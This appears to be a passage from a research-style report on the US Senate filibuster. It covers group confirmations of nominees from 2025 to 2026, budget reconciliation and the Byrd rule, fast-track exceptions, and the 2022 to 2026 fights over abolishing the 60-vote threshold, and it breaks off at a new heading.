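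Negotiators made a last attempt at a compromise on September 11, proposing to limit each group to 15 nominees. The Senate needed unanimous consent to take up the proposal that day, and at least one senator objected. Democrats asked to continue the talks into the weekend, but Republicans refused.

A limit of 15 nominees per group would have saved time only if the deal had also shortened debate. Under the new procedure, the Senate votes first on a resolution naming the group and then on the group itself, with up to 30 hours of debate each time. Brookings puts the total at about 62.5 hours for a group of any size. Taking 15 nominees one by one, at three and a half hours each, would need only 52.5 hours. The new procedure saves time for groups of 18 or more, and it has no upper limit on group size.

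The precedents do not cover judges with life tenure, from the district courts to the Supreme Court. They also exclude the 21 posts that kept the 30-hour limit in 2019. These are the heads of the 15 executive departments and six other officials, including the chair of the Federal Reserve and the director of national intelligence. The Senate must still take up each of these nominees separately. But a majority could remove these exclusions the same way it removed the old threshold.

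### Confirmations in groups

The Senate confirmed the first 48 nominees on September 18, 2025, by 51 votes to 47. It had confirmed five groups by August 2026:

| Group confirmed | Nominees | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2025 | 48 | 48 |
| October 7, 2025 | 107 | 155 |
| December 18, 2025 | 97 | 252 |
| May 2026 | 49 | 301 |
| August 2026 | 74 | 375 |

The Senate Majority Leader's office reports that the Senate confirmed 417 civilian nominees in 2025, about 60 percent of them in groups. In July 2026 the office expected the fifth group to raise the share for Trump's second term to 63 percent, according to *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026). The office has an interest in presenting the change as a success, but its figures are easy to check against roll calls. On August 7 the Senate approved nominees for the Interior and Energy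 departments and a new head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (Quiñones, *Senate confirms Interior, DOE nominees*, 2026).

Brookings calculated that the first two groups saved the equivalent of 76.5 days in session, or a fifth of all the time the Senate sat in 2021 and 2022. The estimate assumes that the majority would otherwise have confirmed each nominee individually. If the majority would instead have left many of the posts empty, the change saved less time but filled more jobs.

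Opponents looked for other ways to delay nominees. The rules require a majority of a committee's members to be present when it approves a nominee, but committees often approve uncontroversial nominees by voice vote, which leaves no proof that a majority was there. In September 2025 this exposed dozens of nominees to points of order. Republicans themselves sent ten prospective U.S. attorneys back to committee so that it could approve them again in a way opponents could not challenge.

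In late 2025 Bennet delayed a vote on a group of 88 nominees because of a problem with one of them, and Republicans returned with a group of nearly 100, according to Fox News' *Senate majority leader accuses Dems of throwing 'temper tantrum'*. On July 16, 2026, Democrats relaxed their blockade only slightly, letting five civilian nominees through on a voice vote, the first of Trump's second term.

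### Whether each change made the next one easier

If using the nuclear option makes a majority more willing to use it again, fewer of its members should object each time. The record gives some support to this:

| Date | What the majority changed | For the change | Against | Majority-party senators against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Cloture threshold for most nominees | 52 | 48 | 3 |
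| April 2017 | Cloture threshold for the Supreme Court | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| April 2019 | Debate time after cloture | 51 | 48 | 2 |
| September 11, 2025 | Threshold for resolutions naming a group | 53 | 45 | 0 |
| September 17, 2025 | Threshold for confirming a group | 52 | 47 | 0 |

Dissent was low throughout, so these figures prove little. There is better evidence that each majority copied the last one's methods. McConnell presented his change as an application of Reid's, and Thune's staff already had a way around a filibuster of the appeal. Earlier changes also gave later majorities an excuse. Republicans in 2017 could say that Democrats had started it, and in 2025 Cornyn called the change a "restoration option" because it would return the Senate to the way it used to work.

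The loss of the veto may also have encouraged the delays that led to the later changes. When 41 senators could defeat a nominee, the majority had to bargain with them, and most nominees passed without a roll call. Once the minority could no longer defeat anyone, it had less to gain from cooperating. The Congressional Research Service found that an average of 91 percent of confirmed nominees avoided a roll call between 2003 and 2012. By 2023–2024, only 37 percent of civilian nominees did.

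But the rule changes can't explain the whole decline, because the share dropped to zero in 2025, six years after the last one. The obvious candidate for the cause of that drop is growing hostility between the parties, which could also account for much of the earlier decline.

The changes also did not lead straight to the end of the filibuster for bills. In April 2017, as Republicans were changing the rule for the Supreme Court, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting the 60-vote threshold for legislation. Many of the Republicans who signed had just voted to abolish the threshold for Gorsuch's nomination. Senators evidently did not think one exception committed them to another, at least not to one that would affect their own power over legislation.

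### How the choice of nominees changed

Since the rule change of 2017, the Senate has confirmed four justices, none with as many as 60 votes. Gorsuch had the support of three Democrats, Kavanaugh of one and Barrett of none, while three Republicans voted for Biden's nominee, Ketanji Brown Jackson. Obama's nominees, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, won 68 and 63 votes. But Clarence Thomas in 1991 and Alito in 2006 were confirmed under the old rule with 52 and 58 votes, because not all of their opponents were willing to filibuster. The rule change may therefore have affected presidents' choices less than senators' growing willingness to filibuster would have anyway.

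District courts allow a rough comparison, because home-state senators can still veto nominees. By custom, the Judiciary Committee does not act on a district court nominee until both senators from the state have returned a form called a blue slip. In July 2026 the Senate confirmed Michael Martin, a longtime federal prosecutor, to a district court in Michigan. Both of the state's senators, who are Democrats, had returned blue slips, and more than ten Democrats voted for him. Trump evidently chose someone they could accept. But a district court matters far less than the Supreme Court, so Democrats would probably have fought less hard over this seat under any rule.

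Schumer warned before the September 2025 change that "historically bad nominees" for executive posts would only get worse. It is hard to tell whether they did. Most nominees who fail do so before reaching the floor. Under Biden, the Senate confirmed 89 percent of all nominees but 97 percent of those a committee had sent to the floor. Brookings found that committees were holding hearings for nearly all of Trump's nominees and taking slightly longer over them than under Biden. Those figures end on September 16, 2025, two days before the first group vote, so they cannot show whether committees later became less careful.

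Opposition within the majority party has become the main danger for a nominee. By November 2025 the White House had withdrawn more than 50 nominees, the most in any single year for decades, and a growing number had given up because too few Republicans would vote for them (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Nominees Withdraw at Record Rate as Rare GOP Dissent Grows*, 2025). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, did not plan to vote for Paul Ingrassia, Trump's choice to lead an office that protects whistleblowers, after racist messages became public (Everett, *Republicans set to reject Trump nominee Ingrassia after offensive texts*, 2025). Withdrawals may have risen because Trump was choosing worse nominees, or because Republican senators were examining them more closely now that Democrats could not stop them.

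Confirming nominees in groups gave individual Republican senators a new kind of hold. Any one of them can keep a nominee out of a group, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump’s Diplomatic Nominees* (2026). No rule gives them this power, but a leader with 53 votes does not want to risk a hundred confirmations over one nominee.

In December 2026 Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican about to leave the Senate, used this power several times. *GOP Senator Unloads on Three Trump Ambassador Picks* (Kaloi, 2026) reports that he refused to confirm three nominees for ambassador because of their alleged roles in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He also held up a nominee because she had not been paired with a Democrat, according to *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees* (Neenan, 2026). One senator in the majority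 could therefore still block a nominee whom the whole minority could not stop.

In October, Everett (2026) reported in *Democratic-controlled Senate would confirm ‘very few’ Trump nominees* that most of the president's choices were unlikely to be confirmed if Democrats won. Chastain (2026) later wrote in *Senate Republicans Race to Confirm 100 Trump Nominees* that Thune was trying to confirm about 100 more nominees before the end of the year because Democrats were about to take over with 56 seats. The changes of 2013 to 2025 all help a president whose party controls the Senate. From January 2027, Trump will face a majority that can block his nominees without a filibuster, as McConnell's majority blocked Garland.

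## Budget reconciliation and other routes around the filibuster

Senate majorities ended the filibuster for nominations by reinterpreting the rules. For some kinds of legislation, Congress has removed it by passing laws that limit debate. The most important of these exceptions is budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending. Republicans used it in July 2025 to pass President Trump's main tax and spending law in the Senate by 51 votes to 50, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

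### How reconciliation works

Congress created reconciliation in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 and first used it in 1980. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which senators cannot filibuster. The resolution instructs certain committees to draft legislation changing taxes or spending by a given amount. The Budget Committee in each chamber combines the drafts into one bill without altering their substance, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) explains. The Senate can debate that bill for no more than 20 hours. Senators then vote on one amendment after another in a "vote-a-rama" that often lasts all night. A simple majority can pass the bill. By August 2022, 23 reconciliation bills had become law and presidents had vetoed four more.

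Congress generally adopts one budget resolution per fiscal year, which in most cases limits a majority to one round of reconciliation. The parliamentarian has advised that a revised resolution could allow another round if the economy changed or an emergency arose, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate moves reconciliation 2.0 to the floor for debate after stalled negotiations* (2026).

Because nobody can filibuster a reconciliation bill, senators soon began adding unrelated proposals. In 1985 Robert Byrd, then the minority leader, complained that one bill contained 122 of them. The Senate adopted his remedy, known as the Byrd rule, 96 to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990. The rule lets any senator raise a point of order against a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. If the point of order succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead.

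A provision is extraneous if it fails any one of six tests. In 2025, for example, Republicans wanted to charge immigrants $1,000 to apply for asylum:

| A provision is extraneous if it | The $1,000 asylum fee |
|---|---|
| Does not change spending or revenue | Passes, because the fee brings in money |
| Increases the deficit when its committee has not followed its budget instructions | Passes, because the fee reduces the deficit |
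| Is outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it | Passes if it came from the Judiciary Committee, which handles immigration |
| Has a budgetary effect that is "merely incidental" to its other effects | Doubtful, because the main effect might be to discourage applications |
| Increases the deficit after the years that the bill covers | Passes, because the fee reduces the deficit |
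| Changes Social Security | Passes |

Bloomberg Government's *Immigrant Fees, Speedy Deportations Hit Senate Snag in GOP Bill* (2025) reports that Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, found that the fee did not qualify. It probably failed the "merely incidental" test, which requires more judgment than the others because many policies affect both the budget and something else.

Staff from both parties argue over doubtful provisions in front of the parliamentarian, usually before the bill reaches the floor. If she advises against a provision, its supporters often rewrite it. In June 2025 the parliamentarian, MacDonough, objected to new limits on the taxes that states charge hospitals and other providers to help fund Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Mascaro (2025) described these limits as central to the bill in *Top Senate rulemaker tells GOP that some Medicaid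 spending cuts*. Republicans delayed the limits by a year, and MacDonough then accepted them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senate begins reconciliation bill 'vote-a-rama' amid GOP's narrow margins, last-minute tweaks*.

Waiving the Byrd rule takes 60 votes, as does overturning the presiding officer's ruling. The Congressional Research Service found that 73 of 83 points of order under the rule succeeded between 1985 and August 2022, and that the Senate rejected 60 of 69 requests for a waiver. At least 51 senators supported the waiver in 23 of those 60 rejections. The minority therefore keeps a veto within reconciliation, but only over provisions that fail the rule's tests.

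### Fast-track laws for trade, military bases and regulations

In her book *Exceptions to the Rule*, the political scientist Molly Reynolds counted 161 provisions adopted between 1969 and 2014 that protect some future piece of legislation from a filibuster. Some also forbid amendments or stop a committee from holding the legislation back.

Many of these laws let somebody outside the Senate draft a proposal and then guarantee it a vote. Since the early 1970s, presidents have negotiated trade agreements under laws that let Congress accept or reject a deal but not filibuster or amend it. Other governments would have less reason to make concessions if senators could rewrite the deal afterward. An independent commission decides which military bases to close, and Congress votes on the list as a whole. Most senators would fight to keep a base in their own state, so a bill they wrote themselves might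 close very few, even if nearly all of them wanted to save the money.

Other laws make it easier for Congress to overrule the executive branch. A 1976 law caps Senate debate on a resolution to block a major arms sale at ten hours. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a limited period to overturn a new agency rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The president can veto the resolution, so the act mainly helps a new president whose party controls Congress remove the previous administration's rules. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections*, Congress used the act to repeal 16 of Barack Obama's rules in 2017 and 2018 and three of Donald Trump's in 2021 and 2022. Congress passed ten resolutions against Joe Biden's rules in 2023 and 2024, and Biden vetoed them all.

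Reynolds argues that majorities create these exceptions when they expect to gain help in keeping control of the Senate, because the exceptions give their members achievements to claim or spare them blame. The minority can usually filibuster the law that creates an exception, so some of its members often have to agree to it. Military bases create the same problem for senators in both parties, which gives both a reason to agree. These exceptions are the result of a bargain, whereas a majority can use the nuclear option without the minority's agreement. In 2025, however, Republicans extended two of these procedures over the minority's objections.

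### California's waivers and the "current policy" baseline

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government's if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Under one waiver, the state planned to end sales of most new gasoline cars by 2035. In February 2025, Trump's EPA sent three waivers to Congress as if they were rules, so that Republicans could overturn them under the Congressional Review Act. Reynolds recounts in *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act* that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded in 2023 that such a waiver is not a rule, and that MacDonough followed this view.

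In January John Thune compared overruling the parliamentarian to killing the filibuster, according to the Eno Center. On May 21 he found a way to avoid a direct vote against her advice. While the Senate was considering a different resolution, about hydrogen vehicles, he raised a point of order that senators could raise points of order under the act, whose text was unclear on this. Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican presiding, put the question to the Senate instead of ruling on it, and Thune won, 51 to 46. He then won a second point of order by the same margin, establishing that a resolution could use the fast track if the agency had submitted its action as a rule. The next day the Senate overturned the first waiver, 51 to 44, as NOTUS's *Senate Overturns California's Electric Vehicle Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian* reported.

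Thune insisted that the votes had "nothing to do with the legislative filibuster", according to Axios' *Senate nixes California car-emission rules after procedural spat* (2025). Ordinary bills still needed 60 votes. But an administration can now make many more decisions eligible for repeal by sending them to Congress as rules. The Eno Center thinks these could include licenses and other orders about individual cases, and Democrats mentioned offshore leases and permits to export natural gas. Chuck Schumer warned that his party would use the precedent too.

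A month later Republicans got around the Byrd rule by changing how they measured a bill's cost. The 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. Compared with current law, extending them would add about $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and more after that, according to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*. The extension would therefore fail the rule's test on deficits in later years. Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that existing tax cuts continue and so counts extending them as free. On that basis the tax section added no more than $1.5 trillion by 2034 and did not increase deficits afterward.

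Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Budget Committee, chose the baseline. Democrats wanted to meet with the parliamentarian about it, but a committee spokesperson told Deseret News (2025) that no meeting was necessary because the Budget Act gave Graham the authority to decide. The presiding officer accepted his figures, and Democrats appealed on June 30 and lost, 53 to 47 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). The Byrd rule's 60-vote requirement for overturning a ruling normally protects the minority, but here it protected the majority because the presiding officer had ruled in its favor.

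### Immigration funding and the SAVE America Act

Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, through bills that need 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority can demand concessions every year. After federal officers shot and killed two protesters in Minneapolis in early 2026, Democrats refused to fund immigration enforcement without changes to the officers' tactics. The standoff lasted 115 days, according to WNYC's *House passes bill to fund ICE and Border Patrol*. Republicans ended it with a reconciliation bill that provided the money without the changes. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 47 (Johnson and Turner, 2026, *Senate Republicans Pass Reconciliation Bill After Marathon Amendment Voting Session*), and Trump signed it on June 10.

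The new law provides $70 billion through fiscal year 2029, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs the Secure America Act into law* (2026). Until that money runs out, Democrats will have much less leverage over these agencies. Some Republicans were also uneasy about using reconciliation for annual funding. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, called it "a bad practice" in Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026), though he blamed Senate Democrats most. The Byrd rule still had some effect, because MacDonough advised against $1 billion for the Secret Service connected to Trump's planned White House ballroom.

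Trump's top legislative priority, the SAVE America Act, was much harder to fit into a budget bill. It would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote and show identification at the polls. After weeks of floor debate failed to produce 60 votes, Republicans tried to attach the act to the immigration package, but in April the Senate rejected an amendment by John Kennedy of Louisiana, 48 to 50. Democracy Docket's *Senate rejects bid to revive SAVE America Act* (2026) names four Republicans who voted no: Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Thom Tillis.

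On June 4 Republicans asked the Senate to waive the budget rules for two versions of the proposal. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026) recorded 48 votes to 50 for Graham's version and 50 to 49 for one by Mike Lee of Utah. Lee's version had a majority but needed 60 votes. In theory Republicans could have ignored the parliamentarian, whose opinions are only advice. Trump demanded that Thune fire her, but Thune refused, saying that the job needed "a fair referee" and that her rulings went against both parties.

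House Republicans then tried to rewrite the election measures as a budget item. In July they passed a blueprint for a third reconciliation package, which would offer grants to states instead of imposing requirements on them. Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, complained that Democratic states would never take the money. "I'm not a big fan of carrots. I like sticks," he said, according to Axios' *House GOP passes blueprint for reconciliation 3.0* (2026). Thune planned to keep the blueprint in reserve in case of a government shutdown. Scripps News' *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026) reported that the Senate left for its August recess without passing the act.

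### How reconciliation changes laws

Lawmakers who use reconciliation often have to replace a requirement with a payment, as House Republicans did with the election grants. They may also have to give a law an expiration date. The 2001 tax cuts were set to expire after ten years because a permanent cut would have violated the Byrd rule. The "current policy" baseline removed that constraint in 2025, at least for extending existing tax cuts.

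The Byrd rule forces lawmakers to drop other provisions entirely. In 1993 negotiators took more than 150 items out of one bill, including some that both chambers had approved by large majorities. House Democrats complained that the rule even excluded money-saving measures when the Congressional Budget Office could not estimate the savings. In 2009 Senate Democrats worried that a health care law passed this way would end up like "Swiss cheese", so they used the regular process while they had 60 seats and kept reconciliation as a fallback. Opponents also used the rule to strike the titles "Tax Cuts and Jobs Act" in 2017 and "Inflation Reduction Act" in 2022, although people still use both names.

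### Do these routes protect the filibuster or weaken it?

*Molly Reynolds' Exceptions to the Rule*, the R Street Institute's review of Reynolds's book, argues that such exceptions reduce demand for abolishing the filibuster, because a determined majority has another way to pass what it wants. The immigration standoff fits this argument well, since Republicans faced months of obstruction on a central issue and chose reconciliation over the nuclear option. But they may not have had the votes to end the filibuster anyway, so we can't tell whether they would have abolished it without reconciliation.

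Reynolds herself, however, wrote after the votes on California's waivers that the Senate was "on a slow march to majority rule", and that every extension of these procedures was another step. She expects a future majority to abolish the filibuster for legislation to achieve a much larger policy goal. The tax baseline and the immigration bill, which both came later, support her view that the exceptions are growing. But reconciliation remained limited. A year after the baseline vote, Republicans still could not use it to pass a voting law that their president badly wanted.

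The two arguments are compatible. Each new exception gives the majority one less reason to abolish the filibuster but also leaves the minority with less to block. A simple majority can now change taxes and most benefit programs, repeal many agency decisions, and fund some agencies for years at a time. The filibuster still covers most laws that regulate conduct and involve little spending, such as those on voting, labor standards and crime. A party that mainly wants tax cuts can therefore pass them without changing the filibuster, but a party that wants a new voting law has to find 60 votes or change the rule.

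## Attempts to end the filibuster on legislation, 2022 to 2026

Both parties have tried to pass a national voting law in the Senate without 60 votes. In January 2022 Democrats proposed an exception to the filibuster for one bill, which would have made voting easier. In 2026 Republicans wanted stricter identification checks, and President Trump pressed them to abolish the filibuster altogether. Each majority had enough seats to change the rule, but some of its own members refused.

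### The voting rights exception of January 2022

Democrats held 50 Senate seats in 2021 and 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties for them. Republicans filibustered the Democrats' two main voting bills. The Freedom to Vote Act would have set national standards for early and mail voting and restricted gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. The John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act would have revived a requirement, disabled by the Supreme Court in 2013, that places with a record of discrimination get federal approval to change their voting rules. In January 2022 the House combined the two into one bill and sent it to the Senate.

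On January 19 a cloture vote on the combined bill failed. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, responded by proposing a talking filibuster for that bill only. Republicans could have delayed the bill by speaking, but once they stopped, a simple majority could have passed it. According to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, 48 senators voted for the change, and two Democrats, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, sided with the Republicans. All 50 Republicans opposed it, so it lost 48 to 52.

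Manchin and Sinema both supported the voting bill itself. Manchin said rule changes should have support from both parties, and that letting one party run the Senate alone would deepen the country's divisions. Sinema made a similar argument in a floor speech six days before the vote. She also feared that federal law would swing back and forth whenever control of the Senate changed. In a Washington Post column in June 2021, she had asked whether Democrats would want their voting law repealed a few years later and replaced by a national voter ID requirement or limits on voting by mail.

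Sinema's example was a good forecast of what Republicans would want. By March 2026 Trump was demanding a voter ID law and a ban on mail voting, and the filibuster was the Democrats' main means of stopping him. Her opponents could reply that Democrats had lost a law they considered essential in order to keep a rule that the next majority might abolish anyway.

The day after the 2022 vote, the columnist Jonathan Chait predicted that Democrats would end the filibuster the next time they gained control. He wrote that nearly the whole party had concluded that it hurt them more than Republicans in the long run (Political Wire's *The Filibuster Is Living on Borrowed Time* (2022)). Democrats kept the Senate that November but lost the House, so they had little reason to try again. Manchin and Sinema had both left the Senate by January 2025.

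### The shutdown of autumn 2025

Republicans then controlled the presidency and both chambers, with 53 seats in the Senate. On October 1, 2025, much of the government shut down because a bill to fund it was being filibustered by Democrats, who wanted Congress to extend health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. Republicans held repeated cloture votes on the bill and fell about five votes short each time.

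On October 30 Trump told Republican senators to end the filibuster and reopen the government themselves. He repeated the demand at a breakfast with them on November 5, the day after Democrats had won several state elections. He argued that Democrats would abolish the filibuster as soon as they could, so Republicans would gain nothing by keeping it. John Thune, the majority leader, again said that there weren't enough votes to end it.

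The minority conceded first. On November 9, eight members of the Democratic caucus voted for cloture on a funding deal, bringing the total to exactly 60 votes. Three had supported the earlier funding bill from the start, and the other five settled for a promise of a later vote on the subsidies. The government reopened on November 12, after 43 days.

The filibuster survived the shutdown partly because a few senators stopped using it. Trump's demand may have hastened their decision, but they had other reasons to settle. Millions of people had gone without food aid, and the government had begun to cut flights because it was short of air traffic controllers. A shutdown is also an unusually poor reason to change a rule permanently, since it will probably end within weeks anyway.

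### The SAVE America Act on the floor

Filibustering a voting bill puts no such pressure on the minority, because no part of the government shuts down if the bill fails. In early March 2026, Trump vowed to sign almost no other bills until Congress passed the SAVE America Act, the Republicans' bill on voter ID and proof of citizenship.

Many supporters of the SAVE America Act wanted Thune to force a talking filibuster instead of abolishing the 60-vote threshold. Thune ruled this out the week before the debate began, saying there weren't enough votes to begin a talking filibuster or sustain one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune schedules doomed SAVE America Act vote as MAGA pushes filibuster showdown*. Several Republicans thought a talking filibuster would amount to abolishing the threshold. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called Thune's plan to hold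 a vote he expected to lose "performance theater."

The following week, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to take up the bill. A simple majority was enough because the bill arrived as a message from the House, and senators cannot filibuster a motion to consider such a message. Democrats had used the same procedure in 2022.

Thune gave Fox News two reasons for not going further. A talking filibuster would use up floor time during another shutdown, this one at the Department of Homeland Security. He also said his staff had studied the history and found no modern case in which the tactic had led to a bill's passage. The tariff laws of 1921 and 1922 did pass that way, about a century earlier.

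Republicans instead allowed unlimited debate but prevented Democrats from offering unlimited amendments. They knew they might not have the votes to defeat some of those amendments, which could have changed the bill drastically. Mike Lee of Utah, the bill's lead sponsor, wanted to continue the debate for "as long as it takes" to wear the Democrats down. But the Democrats could still block the bill by voting against cloture, without having to talk.

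On March 26 cloture failed, 53 to 47, on an amendment to the SAVE America Act by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026) recorded a second failure by the same margin that day, on a motion to take up a Homeland Security funding bill. Before adjourning at 2:33 a.m., the Senate passed an amended version of the funding bill by voice vote. Senators were able to bargain over funding that night, but neither side offered a version of the SAVE America Act that the other could accept.

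### The holdouts in Trump's own party

In July, after Republicans had also failed to attach the act to a budget bill, Trump again demanded that they abolish the filibuster and insisted that Thune had the votes. Thune disagreed, saying "That must be a different form of math," according to Roll Call. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska said she wasn't interested.

John Curtis of Utah wrote in the Wall Street Journal on July 30 that he would not support ending or altering the filibuster under any circumstances. He argued that a party that did so would see its agenda face "guaranteed death come the next majority." A majority that can pass a law with 51 votes has to expect a later majority to repeal it the same way. His argument resembles Sinema's, but he applied it to his own party's laws as well as the other side's.

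Republicans could lose only three of their 53 votes and still prevail, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota complained that the few open opponents made it look as if they alone were standing in the way. He thought another 25 or 30 Republicans agreed with them but would not admit it. If he was right, Trump could have won over every open opponent and still lost by a wide margin. But Cramer had an interest in making his position look popular, and some of those senators might have sided with Trump in a public vote. The roll call Schumer forced in 2022 showed exactly who opposed him, but Thune declined to hold one, so nobody can check Cramer's estimate.

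An undated commentary in Talking Points Memo argues that Republicans keep the filibuster because they mostly want tax cuts and judges, which it does not affect. It adds that the filibuster gives Republican leaders an excuse not to act on proposals they would rather avoid, such as a national abortion ban. This explanation fits the party's heavy use of budget reconciliation, but it fits the fight over the SAVE America Act less well, because that bill was the president's top priority and most Republican senators voted for it.

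Several senators have changed sides. Lee signed the 2017 letter defending the filibuster and then led the campaign to abolish it. John Cornyn of Texas announced his support for abolishing it in March 2026, while Trump's support in his primary was at stake. Trump endorsed Cornyn's opponent, and Cornyn lost. At the end of July, Cornyn shared Curtis's article online without comment.

John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, promised to end the filibuster when he ran in 2022. In July 2026 he called that position "horribly wrong" and said the filibuster was a critical defense against Trump. His party was in the minority at the time, but he still opposed abolition after it won the Senate that November. Pramila Jayapal, a leading progressive in the House, openly tied her position to which party held power. After the 2024 elections, she said she was not calling for abolition while Republicans held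 a trifecta (the presidency and both chambers), but would have done so if Democrats had won one, as WelcomeStack reports.

### The Democratic majority of 2027

Democrats gained nine seats in those elections and will hold 56 from January 3, 2027. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, Greene (2026) calls this their largest majority since 2009. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, they will still need four Republicans to win cloture on it.

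The arithmetic for changing the rule is more favorable than it was for either earlier majority:

| Majority | Seats | Votes needed to change the rule | Defections it can afford | Known opponents in its ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, January 2022 | 50 | 50 and the vice president | 0 | 2 |
| Republicans, 2026 | 53 | 50 and the vice president | 3 | At least 5 |
| Democrats, January 2027 | 56 | 51 | 5 | At least 4 |

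The first row counts opponents of Schumer's exception, and the other two count opponents of abolition. The five Republicans are Thune, Murkowski, Curtis, Cramer and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) identifies the four in the Democratic caucus as Fetterman, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine, an independent. Two more opponents would save the filibuster. Andy Kim of New Jersey has called a rule change "a double-edged sword" and wants to try other options first.

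Independent Voter News adds that narrower changes, such as a talking filibuster or exceptions for certain kinds of bills, seem to have broader support. The 2022 vote supports this. Three of the four known opponents of abolition, Rosen, Warner and King, voted for Schumer's exception, although it covered only one bill, which a Democratic president was ready to sign. The fourth, Fetterman, was not yet a senator.

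On December 1 Senate Democrats elected Schumer as their leader for the new Congress, reportedly by 38 to 12 (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, called the filibuster anti-democratic and wanted to abolish it. Asked about the filibuster after the vote, Schumer said only that his caucus would soon start discussing it at great length.

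The result is weak evidence of how Democrats would vote on the rule. Schumer led the attempt to weaken it in 2022, but he has declined to take a position since the midterms. Van Hollen did not promise to force a change. He said the decision was not his alone, according to News From The States' *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster* (2026). In a letter to colleagues, he proposed that they first look for four Republican votes on each bill and discuss how much obstruction would justify a change. He also wanted to keep long debate, which he distinguished from "blocking legislation while sitting at home."

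Some of the new senators are less patient. James Talarico of Texas wants to end the filibuster outright and calls it a "Jim Crow relic," a reference to its use in defense of segregation (Mathis (2026), in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*). Senate Democrats could also face pressure from House Democrats, whose majority will be large enough to pass quite liberal bills that then fail in the Senate (Phillips (2026), in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*).

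### Change the rule in 2027 or wait until 2029

The main argument for waiting is that Trump can veto bills until January 2029. He has repeatedly hinted that he will obstruct the Democrats' program, according to Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*. To override him, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, on the November estimate of their House majority, 31 Republican representatives, as Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates. Abolishing the filibuster would change what becomes law in only one of these cases, assuming that the House has passed the bill and all 100 senators vote:

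| Senators for the bill | Trump's response | With the filibuster | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 59 | Accepts it | Fails in the Senate | Becomes law |
| 51 to 59 | Vetoes it | Fails in the Senate | Fails at the White House |
| 60 to 66 | Accepts it | Becomes law | Becomes law |
| 60 to 66 | Vetoes it | Fails at the White House | Fails at the White House |
| 67 or more, with two-thirds of the House | Either | Becomes law | Becomes law |

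The first row would require a bill that Trump accepts but that fewer than four Republican senators will support. Such bills are probably rare but possible. Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, recounts that Trump has said he would work with Democrats to cap credit card interest at ten percent, and that in July 2026 he let a housing bill become law without signing it.

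Waiting would also let Democrats see the results of the 2028 elections first. If they abolish the filibuster in 2027 and Republicans then win the presidency and both chambers, Republicans could pass any bill they agree on from January 2029 without Democratic votes. If Democrats win instead, they can abolish the filibuster then and start passing bills by simple majority immediately. Mesa thinks a decisive fight over the filibuster is unlikely before that election.

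Michael Tomasky, the editor of The New Republic, disagrees. In *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* (2026), he calls a Democratic Senate facing a Republican president "exactly the right time to move." A week earlier, in *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* (2026), he warned that if Democrats did nothing about the filibuster, they would fail and help another Republican win the presidency in 2028.

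Others on the left have made related arguments. In *Veto This*, Lynch (2026) urges Democrats to send Trump a series of bold, popular bills to overcome their reputation for weakness. Such bills belong in the table's second row, where they fail either way, but without the filibuster the president has to veto them himself. In *Democrats have to come in strong*, Clawson (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who said it would be "a tremendous breach of faith" to spend two years waiting for a Democratic trifecta, and concludes that abolishing the filibuster should be the first step.

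It is uncertain whether vetoed bills would help Democrats win in 2028. Bargaining is a stronger reason to act early. Dorf suggests that Democrats could add limits on Trump's tariff powers or on the war with Iran to budget legislation, so that vetoing it would risk a shutdown. The Senate parliamentarian might find that such limits do not belong in a reconciliation bill, but her objection would not matter if 51 votes could pass any bill. Trump could still refuse to sign, so the tactic's value depends on how much he fears a shutdown.

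The size of the majority also matters. In 2022 Democrats had a president eager to sign their bill but were two votes short of changing the rule. In 2027 they may have enough votes to change it but no president who would sign their bills. By 2029 they could have both, or they could have lost enough seats that one or two reluctant senators could again block the change.

### The fear that the other party will act first

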